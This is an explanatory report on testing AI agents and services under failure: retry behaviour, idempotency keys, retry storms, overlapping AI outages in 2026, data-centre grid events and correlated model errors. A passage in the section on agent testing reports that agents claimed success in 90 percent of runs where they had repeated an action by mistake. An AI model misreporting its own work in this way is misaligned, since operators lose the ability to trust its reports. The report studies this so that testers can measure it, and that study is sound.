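One of Netflix's services stores where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should still play, but from the beginning. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how Netflix would check this. Its software picks 1 percent of users at random, makes their requests to that service fail, and compares those users with another 1 percent.

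Several rules limit the damage. The software stops an experiment if too many users have trouble starting a video. Together, the experiments under way may affect at most 5 percent of a region's traffic. They run only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, when engineers are at work, and never while Netflix is moving traffic away from a failed region.

Netflix exposed a load-dependent defect in one experiment by adding about 900 milliseconds to each call that a program made to another service. The program had a limited number of threads, each handling one call at a time, and its time limit was so long that slow calls occupied all of them. With ten threads, the default in Netflix's library, and calls that normally take 20 milliseconds, a program could make 500 calls a second. If each call took 920 milliseconds, it could make only 11. That drop wouldn't be noticed at five calls a second, but at 100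 the program would have to refuse nearly nine in ten. Netflix fixed the defect by shortening the time limit.

### What changes when the system is an agent

Netflix's engineers decide in advance how long a program waits and how often it retries, but an AI agent decides after each failure what to do next. It may repeat the call, check whether the first attempt worked, switch to another tool, ask a person or give up.

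An agent's choice of how to retry a failed call can depend on small details of wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) told models that a call had timed out and that they could safely repeat it with its original key, a code that prevents duplicates. The prompt also listed a second key that would not work. GPT-5.6 Luna used the original key in 39 of 40 trials when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the original key every time. Results from one error message may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will respond to another.

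The tester also can't rely on the agent's own report. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) found that agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs where they had repeated an action by mistake. The tester has to use the tool's records to measure normal behaviour.

### Random faults and faults based on real incidents

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two models that were already old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In half of the main runs, a program injected faults at random into about 17.5 percent of tool calls. The faults included timeouts, incomplete or outdated data, changed data formats, and rate-limit errors, which indicate that the agent has sent too many requests. The study used 320 of its 1,280 runs to compare types of fault.

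| Fault | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Incomplete data only | 78 |
| A mixture, including changed formats | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and reports that some agents abandoned the task after hitting one. But the comparison with timeouts is based on six failures, split five to one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The study tested changed formats only in a mixture with other faults, so it has no separate figure for them.

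Gupta chose how often each fault occurred. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the proportions on real incidents. They collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. They used a language model to sort 57,240 of these discussions by the type and duration of any fault. In the resulting mix, 71 percent of faults were explicit error messages, and 91 percent were permanent, meaning the tool kept failing until someone repaired it.

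In one study, researchers gave 25 tasks to two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They ran each model in three agent frameworks, the software that passes a model's calls to tools. Across 1,350 runs, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with injected faults.

The larger model did not handle faults detectably better than the smaller one. It finished 91.1 percent of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6 percent for the smaller model, and both kept about the same share of their normal scores under faults. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in that share ran from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is too strong because the larger model could still have a substantial advantage.

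The study also provides little evidence about overload. Overload often clears by itself, but only 9 of the 1,905 faults the researchers injected were temporary or intermittent, and retrying cannot fix a permanent fault. Users have little reason to report a failed call that succeeds a minute later. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that public reports overrepresent persistent faults, and they call their mix of faults a stress test.

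### Idempotency, and why it is not enough

After a timeout, an agent may not know whether its action has taken effect. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer $50 and gets no reply. The agent should resend the request if it never arrived, but resending it will charge the customer twice if only the reply was lost.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but charging $50 is not. A payment service can make the charge idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without charging again. This works only if the agent reuses the key when it retries and the service still has the key on record.

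Without a key, a careful agent can check whether the charge exists before retrying. Li tested this in a sandbox of six simulated services, with nine recent models and 25,930 runs. When only the reply was missing, the six strongest models nearly always checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, compared with 18 percent for two weaker models. But when the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the same six models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs.

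That situation is likely at peak load. Suppose a payment service has a 15-second queue and the agent waits only five seconds. The agent checks, finds no charge and sends another request. Both requests then reach the front of the queue, and the customer pays twice. On an idle server the same agent would have made no mistake. (Li chose the delays by rule, so the figure of 56 percent does not show how often this happens in real services.)

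Waiting longer before checking helps if the delay has a known limit. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99 percent of runs. But an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84 percent when the delay could be as long as two hours. Keys worked better than waiting. Across a wider set of faults, making them available for every action that needed one cut duplicates from 28 percent to 4 percent, mainly because agents used them without being told to.

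An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but the agent can't determine from the key alone whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the software that carries out an agent's actions, using 96 recorded responses from two models. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, such as crashes, lost replies and failed disk writes, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. In 200 trials per operating system involving a crash or a repeated request, three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action 117 times, while the full version, which used keys, never repeated it.

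Xu then switched off reconciliation, in which the software checks the tool's records after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the software crashed just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the payment example, the customer has paid once, but the shop doesn't know it and may never send the goods.

This result comes partly from the design of Xu's software, which marked an unfinished action as uncertain and did not send it again. Li proves that resending a request with the same key until the service confirms it also settles the outcome, as long as the service honours the key. With this approach, the agent's software has to save the key where it will survive a crash.

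Xu's full set of safeguards was slow. On Windows it completed 3 actions a second, compared with 21 for the simplest version, and on Linux 42, compared with 319. Xu did not measure how much of the slowdown came from each safeguard or from the test computers' storage. An operator who added similar protection without remeasuring capacity could overload the system at the next peak.

### How three attempts become 27 requests

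An agent's call often passes through a software library and then a gateway on its way to the tool. Each of the three may retry a failed call independently. According to AWS's *Retries*, one of Amazon's libraries makes up to three attempts by default. If the agent, the library and the gateway all do this, a single call could reach the tool up to 27 times.

The gateway sends the request three times before it reports an error. The library treats that as one failed attempt and makes two more, so the tool has now received nine requests. The agent sees a single error and calls the tool twice more, for a total of

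3 × 3 × 3 = 27

requests for one step of the task. With five layers the total would be 243, as Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* points out.

On most days the extra layers have almost no effect, because the attempts stop at the first success. If requests fail independently, the average number of requests sent per step is as follows.

| Share of requests that fail | One layer, up to 3 attempts | Three layers, up to 27 attempts |
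|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 percent | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 percent | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 2.71 | 9.4 |
| 100 percent | 3 | 27 |

Testing only ordinary failures would not reveal the difference between the two designs. A retry storm can overload even a tool that normally runs at a tenth of its capacity. A tool that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 100 could receive as many as 2,700 when everything fails.

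Hidden retries can also repeat actions. When Li added a library that retried without notifying the agent, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

### Remedies and what they cost the user

Retrying in only one layer reduces the maximum from 27 requests to three, and Amazon generally recommends it. If only the gateway retries, the agent should not repeat a failed call, so a user may have to restart a task that one more attempt would have saved. If only the agent retries, the user has to wait for the model to respond each time there is a brief network fault.

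A retry budget limits retries to a share of all requests, such as the 10 percent suggested in slides from a 2018 USENIX conference. At that limit, a client can send at most ten retries for every 90 first attempts, which adds no more than 11 percent to the load however many requests fail. With such a budget in all three layers, the load rises by at most 37 percent. During brief faults, however, the budget also blocks some retries that would have succeeded. If 30 of the 90 first attempts fail, 20 get no retry, and those users see an error.

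Randomised waiting, or jitter, prevents retries from arriving together. If 1,000 agents fail in the same second and each waits eight seconds, the tool receives 1,000 requests in one second. If each waits a random time between zero and 16 seconds, about 63 arrive each second. The average wait is still eight seconds, but some users wait nearly twice as long. Jitter spreads retries out without reducing their number, so an overloaded tool may still need a retry budget.

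A circuit breaker temporarily stops all calls to a failing tool. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that acts when at least half of about 20 recent requests have failed. It refuses every request for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test, and normal service resumes if that request succeeds. This gives the tool time to recover, but users whose requests would have succeeded also get errors. Amazon warns that circuit breakers are hard to test and can make recovery take much longer. Agents may also respond to refused calls by switching to another tool, as they usually did after a failure in one of the frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues tested. If thousands of agents switched at once, they could overload the second tool.

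With load shedding, the tool rejects some requests so that it can complete the rest. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* suggests returning the errors to a consistent group of clients. This is especially important for agents, because one rejected call can make a whole task fail. Suppose each task needs 20 calls and the agents do not retry. If the tool rejects 10 percent of calls at random, only 12 percent of tasks finish (0.9²⁰). If it rejects all the calls from 10 percent of tasks, 90 percent finish, though one user in ten gets nothing.

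Google's *Handling Overload* notes that rejecting a very simple request can use almost as many resources as answering it, so clients may have to hold back requests themselves. Google also reports that a risky attempt at load shedding started a cascading failure during a YouTube outage.

### Many agents and one limited tool

In the benchmarks by Gupta, Li and Iannillo and colleagues, a program picks by rule which tool calls fail, so the failure rate stays the same however often the agent retries. If the tool were overloaded, each retry would make the next failure more likely, including for other agents. The benchmarks also run each task with a single agent.

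Some researchers inject faults into groups of agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) concerns faults in the messages agents send each other. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that can produce rate-limit errors, but it too produces them according to a rule.

The HiveMind study comes closest to testing shared load. In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 Claude Code agents that shared one account key. Three failed after connection errors, when each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers then simulated between 5 and 50 agents sharing a model service that accepted 20 to 60 requests a minute. With five agents, none failed. With ten or more, 73 to 100 percent failed, compared with 0 to 18 percent when one program scheduled and retried the requests for all of them.

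The simulated agents stopped at their first error, however, so without the scheduler none retried, and their original requests caused the overload. The researchers argue that separate retries would arrive together and exceed the limit again, but they did not measure this. Their results also varied by chance. In the 11-agent scenario, two agents failed with the full scheduler in one test and none in another.

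No published study appears to have let real agents overload a shared tool through their own retries. Testers could adapt the shock-and-recovery test for servers by replacing the load generator with agents. The tool needs a real queue, a fixed capacity and a complete record of its actions, and the library and gateway need the same settings as in production. To create the shock, testers could freeze the tool for 30 seconds while the agents keep running. They would record the recovery time, how many requests each step of a task produces, how many tasks finish correctly and how many actions happen twice. They would then repeat the test with retries switched off and with each remedy.

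Suppose 200 agents share a tool that can handle 30 requests a second. Each agent calls it every ten seconds, so the normal load is 20 requests a second. If the tool freezes during the test, the queue grows until every request takes longer than the five-second time limit. The tool still processes requests that the agents have abandoned.

If only the library retries, a failing agent sends three requests in 15 seconds, and ten seconds then pass before the model calls the tool again. Together the agents send 24 requests a second, so the tool can catch up after the freeze. If the gateway also tries each request three times, a failing agent sends nine requests in 45 seconds before the ten-second pause. The total rises to about 33 requests a second, and the queue keeps growing after the freeze ends.

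Real agents may respond to an error by giving up, waiting longer or switching tools, and only a test with real models can measure how often they do each. Running hundreds of real agents would be expensive, so a tester could first record how a few dozen respond to each error, program simulated agents to respond in the same proportions, and use real agents only for the settings where recovery is uncertain.

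### Whether to test on live systems

The case for live testing is that no copy reproduces everything in the live system. Basiri and colleagues point out that simulated clients behave differently from real ones and that settings such as DNS may differ. OpenAI's small staging cluster, for example, showed no sign of the coming outage. Systems with agents are even harder to copy because many of the agents' tools belong to other companies.

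A fault-injection test can cause the harm it is meant to detect, as Twitter's load test did. Netflix accepts that every experiment carries this risk, but many engineers may be reluctant to take it. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources on running experiments in production, although this is one of the method's main principles.

Netflix's precautions also exclude many of the conditions a load test should cover. Its experiments end at 5 p.m., but people probably watch most in the evening. They stop during a failover, when spare capacity is lowest. An experiment on 1 percent of users also can't create a retry storm. Suppose a service runs at 40 percent utilisation and a fault makes each affected client send three requests instead of one. Utilisation would rise to only 40.8 percent if the fault affected 1 percent of users, but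 to 120 percent if it affected all of them. Engineers could still predict the overload by counting the extra requests from the small group.

Netflix puts more strain on the system in a monthly exercise that simulates the loss of one of its three Amazon regions. If the regions carry equal traffic, each of the other two receives 50 percent more, so the exercise can succeed in the morning at 60 percent utilisation and fail in the evening at 70 percent.

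Stopping an experiment may not stop the harm, because a retry storm can continue after the injected fault is removed. An agent can also make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending an email twice, whereas a fault at Netflix may only make a viewer find their place in a film again.

Live experiments are reasonable for small faults in actions that only read data or that engineers can easily reverse. Testers can use test accounts for payments and messages. A test that deliberately overloads a tool is better run on an isolated copy, with retry settings and request counts taken from the live system.

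## AI services and data centres that fail at the same time

A company that depends on one AI provider can arrange to switch to another if the first one fails. This would have been little help to many companies on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. A backup has to be working when the main service fails and have enough spare capacity for the traffic that moves to it, and both are less likely at peak load.

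### Three outages in one morning

Most of these times come from the companies' status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
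| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them. OpenAI had a second period of errors after its first fix. Google's Gemini may also have had trouble. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, complaints about Gemini rose sharply between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google's public service history lists no incident that day.

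Outages at any one of these companies are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to be down at once. No report published by early December appears to have established a common cause.

### Shared computers, moving users or chance

The same fault may have affected Claude and Grok. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, and SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements from May 2026 for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area. Anthropic could have been one of the unnamed partners, but neither company has confirmed it, and "infrastructure issue" could describe many other faults.

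A failure in Memphis does not obviously explain ChatGPT's problems, which began 80 minutes after Claude's. OpenAI gave its own explanation, and there is no public sign that it uses the Memphis centre. The largest shared suppliers also seem to have been working, since Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare showed no broad outage.

Users who left Claude and Grok could have overloaded ChatGPT, or raised its traffic enough to expose a latent defect in its routing. The timing partly fits, since 14:43 UTC is mid-morning in New York, when ordinary demand is also rising. But OpenAI's fix took effect while the other two services were still failing and their users presumably still needed an alternative, so extra traffic alone is an unlikely cause. Extra traffic better explains the problems reported at Gemini, where complaints rose for almost exactly the half-hour in which ChatGPT was down,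 although some people may have blamed the wrong service. None of the companies appears to have published the traffic figures needed to settle the question.

Chance is more plausible than it sounds, because incidents are frequent. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counted 24 incidents at Anthropic that month, lasting about 89 hours in total, and 14 at OpenAI. January has 744 hours. If the two companies' incidents were unrelated, the expected number of OpenAI incidents that began during an Anthropic one would be

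14 × 89 / 744 ≈ 1.7

Most of those incidents were minor, and serious ones overlap much less often. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for Claude's website, figures that evidently leave out most minor trouble. If the two services failed independently, both would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, about as much as independent failures would produce in three years.

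Most likely, Claude and Grok failed from a shared cause and OpenAI had a separate fault. This explanation requires only two unrelated events to coincide, which is much less surprising than three.

### What a backup is worth

Suppose two services are each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the year, or about 53 minutes.

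A common cause is one event or shared dependency that makes several components fail together. If each service has downtime d, and a share c of it has a common cause, then

time both are down = c × d + ((1 − c) × d)²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the overlap that happens by chance. If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, the first term is 8.8 hours a year and the second is 43 minutes, about 9.5 hours in total.

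| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two services both down | Three services all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes a year | 32 seconds a year |
| 1 percent | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10 percent | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50 percent | 44 hours | 44 hours |

Adding a third service removes nearly all of the downtime left with two if failures are independent, but about 40 minutes a year if a tenth of the downtime is common to all three. A company with two providers should find out what they share before it pays for a third.

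Peak load can make two services fail at the same time even if they share no equipment. Suppose each is down 1 percent of the time over a year, but only during the same four peak hours each day. Each is then down for 6 percent of those hours. If their failures within those hours are independent, both are down together for 0.36 percent of them, or about 5.3 hours a year. That is six times the 53 minutes expected from the yearly averages alone.

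### When everyone moves to the same backup

These calculations assume that the backup can carry the extra traffic. If one of three equal providers fails and its users split equally between the other two, each of those receives 50 percent more traffic, as in Netflix's exercise with three regions. If the two were at 70 percent utilisation, they reach 105 percent, so one provider's failure overloads both of the others. The same thing happened among Microsoft's gateway servers in November, but no single company controls how traffic moves between separate providers.

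With n equal providers, the rest can absorb the loss of one only if

utilisation ≤ (n − 1) / n

which is 50 percent for two providers, 67 percent for three and 75 percent for four. Staying just under the limit isn't comfortable either. Three providers at 65 percent become two at 97.5 percent, and in the simple queue with one server the average request then takes 14 times as long.

Real providers differ in size, so it matters which one fails. Suppose three providers can handle 600, 250 and 150 requests a second, and all run at 70 percent of capacity. If the smallest fails and its traffic moves to the other two, they rise to 82 percent. If the largest fails, its 420 requests a second move to providers with room for only 120 more, and demand reaches 175 percent of their capacity. Many users would wait for their usual service to come back, but the other two providers would be overloaded if only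 three in ten switched.

A provider can protect itself by turning new users away. Its existing customers then keep their service, but companies that were counting on it as a backup can't use it unless they have paid to reserve capacity.

### How 1,500 megawatts left Virginia's grid

The cause of the September outages is uncertain, but investigators have documented how a large group of data centres in Virginia switched to backup power together on 10 July 2024. About 1,500 megawatts of load (demand for electricity) suddenly left the grid. All of it came from data centres, although it isn't known how many were running AI. In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate load points, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each.

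In its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, traced most of the loss to two automatic systems, one on a power line and one inside the data centres.

At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Equipment at both ends disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, as it should. Many such faults are brief, so the equipment then reconnects the line automatically in case the fault has cleared. Each end made three attempts, the first of them simultaneously, and the fault was still there every time. The original fault and the five reconnections made the voltage nearby drop six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

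A data centre gets through a voltage dip with an uninterruptible power supply, which in most designs runs the equipment from batteries until the voltage recovers and then returns it to the grid. Some data centres also count the dips and, with typical settings, switch to their backup system at the third dip within one minute. They stay on backup until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute, including this one |
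|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. The table also shows that no more than four dips fell within any one minute, so a counter set to five would never have triggered. A counter set to three would not have triggered either if the power company had waited a little over a minute between attempts to reconnect the line.

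A test with one dip would not have revealed this. The batteries would have taken over for a moment, the site would have returned to the grid, and the tester would have recorded a pass. Repeating the test every hour would have given the same result, because the counter only includes dips from the past minute. Three dips in quick succession would have made the site switch to backup, but its operator would probably have counted that as a pass too, since the computers kept running. Someone could see the danger only by knowing that many other sites had similar settings and adding up their megawatts.

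When that much demand disappears, power stations briefly produce too much power. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage rose to 7 percent above normal. NERC judged that neither was dangerous this time, but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grew.

### A larger repeat in July 2026

On 22 July 2026, a wire came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, and about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. It was the largest such event PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. The grid's frequency rose about twice as far as in 2024. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

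*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings, including a timeline from Dominion, the local power company. The line failed at 07:56:09, and an immediate attempt to reconnect it also failed. Further attempts followed at 07:56:25 and 07:56:30, and the first load loss appears at 07:56:33. The third voltage dip therefore came 16 seconds after the first, as in 2024. Counters may well have been responsible again, but the findings do not mention them. PJM says only that the cause was probably how the sites respond to changes in voltage.

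This time the loss of load also cascaded. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes how voltage rose when the first group, 2,970 megawatts, left the grid, causing another 1,099 megawatts to leave about a minute later. (The preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) Even a test with three voltage dips would have missed the second group's response, because those sites reacted to high voltage.

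Losing many data centres' load at once may be most dangerous when demand on the rest of the grid is low. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, points out that generators already at their minimum output cannot reduce it further. PJM's demand that morning was about 100,000 megawatts, and it lost just under 4 percent of that load. On a mild night with demand of 70,000 megawatts, the same loss would have been 5.4 percent, with fewer generators running to absorb it. Studying the grid only at its evening peak would therefore understate the problem.

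### New rules for data centres

Savalia argues that the failure came from uncoordinated protection systems, and that no individual setting was wrong. Data-centre companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected at the same time. Regulators have begun to require coordination.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), NERC told power companies to test new sites before they enter service, with the computers running where feasible. Grid planners also have to collect each site's protection settings and prevent it from disconnecting after ordinary faults.

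In July, FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. The drafts listed in NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) include one on coordinating protection and recording disturbances. They passed NERC's final ballot in October. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would require data centres to stay connected during grid disturbances, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

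NERC's first standards leave out the most direct remedy, a requirement that every site stay connected during disturbances up to a set severity. Wharton expects that requirement in 2027. Texas's own version took effect on 1 August 2026. The national standards will also apply only to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In the 2024 event, the average load point lost about 25 megawatts. One site can have several load points, so it is unclear how much of the lost load was at sites the standards would have covered.

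### Models that make the same mistakes

Two AI models can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer while both services are running normally. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using published answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Set of answers | Models | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
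|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the two best models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

Random guessing is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern too, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. The figures are good evidence that errors are not independent, but they do not show how often two current models will make the same mistake in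 a particular job.

The harm from shared errors depends on how a company uses its backup model. If the backup only takes over when the first model is unavailable, shared errors do little extra harm, because users would have got the same mistakes anyway. They do much more harm if the backup is meant to catch the first model's errors. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a person reviews every question on which the two disagree. If both give the same 100 wrong answers, the person reviews none of them.

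| Assumption | Both wrong | Same wrong answer, so nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random choice among three wrong answers | 10 | about 3 |
| Independent errors, 60 percent agreement | 10 | 6 |
| Half of each model's errors on the same questions, 60 percent agreement | 50 | 30 |

The figures in the last row are invented, except for the 60 percent, but they are realistic in one respect because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. A company that calculated the benefit from each model's accuracy alone would expect about three undetected errors but get 30.

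Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20 percent got none. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, because some applicants are a poor match, but when one model wrongly ranks an applicant low, the others may make the same mistake.

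Research on the problem has continued. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper called "Nine judges, two effective votes", on panels of language models that grade answers. A standard formula shows how nine votes can shrink to two. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth almost exactly two independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

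### Looking for common causes

The first step is a dependency map, which lists what each service needs to work, then what each of those things needs. For an AI provider, it would include computing centres, cloud companies, network suppliers and login systems. A company that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup could have found the possible link through Memphis this way, but only by reading SpaceX's stock-market filing. The map should record settings as well as suppliers. Virginia's data centres had their own backup power, but many of them shared a rule about counting voltage dips.

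Outsiders cannot fully map the links between AI services from public documents. Comparing the services' answers can reveal some of the links that no document mentions. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one sold by Google and the other by the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

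Joint outage records show how often AI services are unavailable at the same time. A company can send a small test request to each of two providers every minute and count the minutes in which both fail. This is more reliable than comparing status pages, because each provider decides what to list. The company should then compare the count with the number expected by chance, calculated separately for busy and quiet hours so that failures caused by high demand at both providers are not mistaken for evidence of shared equipment.

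Ruling out a common cause takes years of records. At the uptime that Notebookcheck reports, ChatGPT is down for about eight hours in 90 days. If a tenth of that downtime had a common cause, it would amount to about 47 minutes, perhaps a single incident, and many 90-day periods would contain none. A quarter without overlapping outages is therefore only weak evidence against a common cause. One long overlap is more informative, because it gives the company a reason to ask both providers what happened.

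The equivalent test for errors in answers is to give both models the same few hundred questions from the company's own work and count how often both are wrong in the same way. People have to supply the correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model overrates less accurate models when it grades them, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

The third method is to rehearse the failover at peak load. Engineers can move a growing share of real traffic to the backup during the busiest hour, and check delays, usage limits and answer quality at each step. They should keep the full load there for an hour or more, since some limits apply to hourly or daily totals.

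Such a rehearsal doesn't show whether the backup provider could cope with a real outage, when thousands of other customers would arrive at the same moment. If the company makes up 1 percent of the provider's traffic, its move alone will hardly add to the load. Only the provider can test for the larger surge, by simulating the arrival of a competitor's users on top of its own peak. A customer can still ask how much capacity its contract reserves, and rehearse what its product does when both services are down. It might handle urgent requests by hand and postpone the rest, but it would need enough staff. Waymo's remote workers, for example, could not keep up when hundreds of cars needed them at once.

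An equivalent test for data centres would take one site with its computers running and replay the voltage recorded in 2024 and 2026, including all the dips and the high voltage that followed. Nobody can safely test a whole region this way, but grid planners could put each site's measured response into a simulation of the grid to see how many megawatts of demand would disconnect at the same time.
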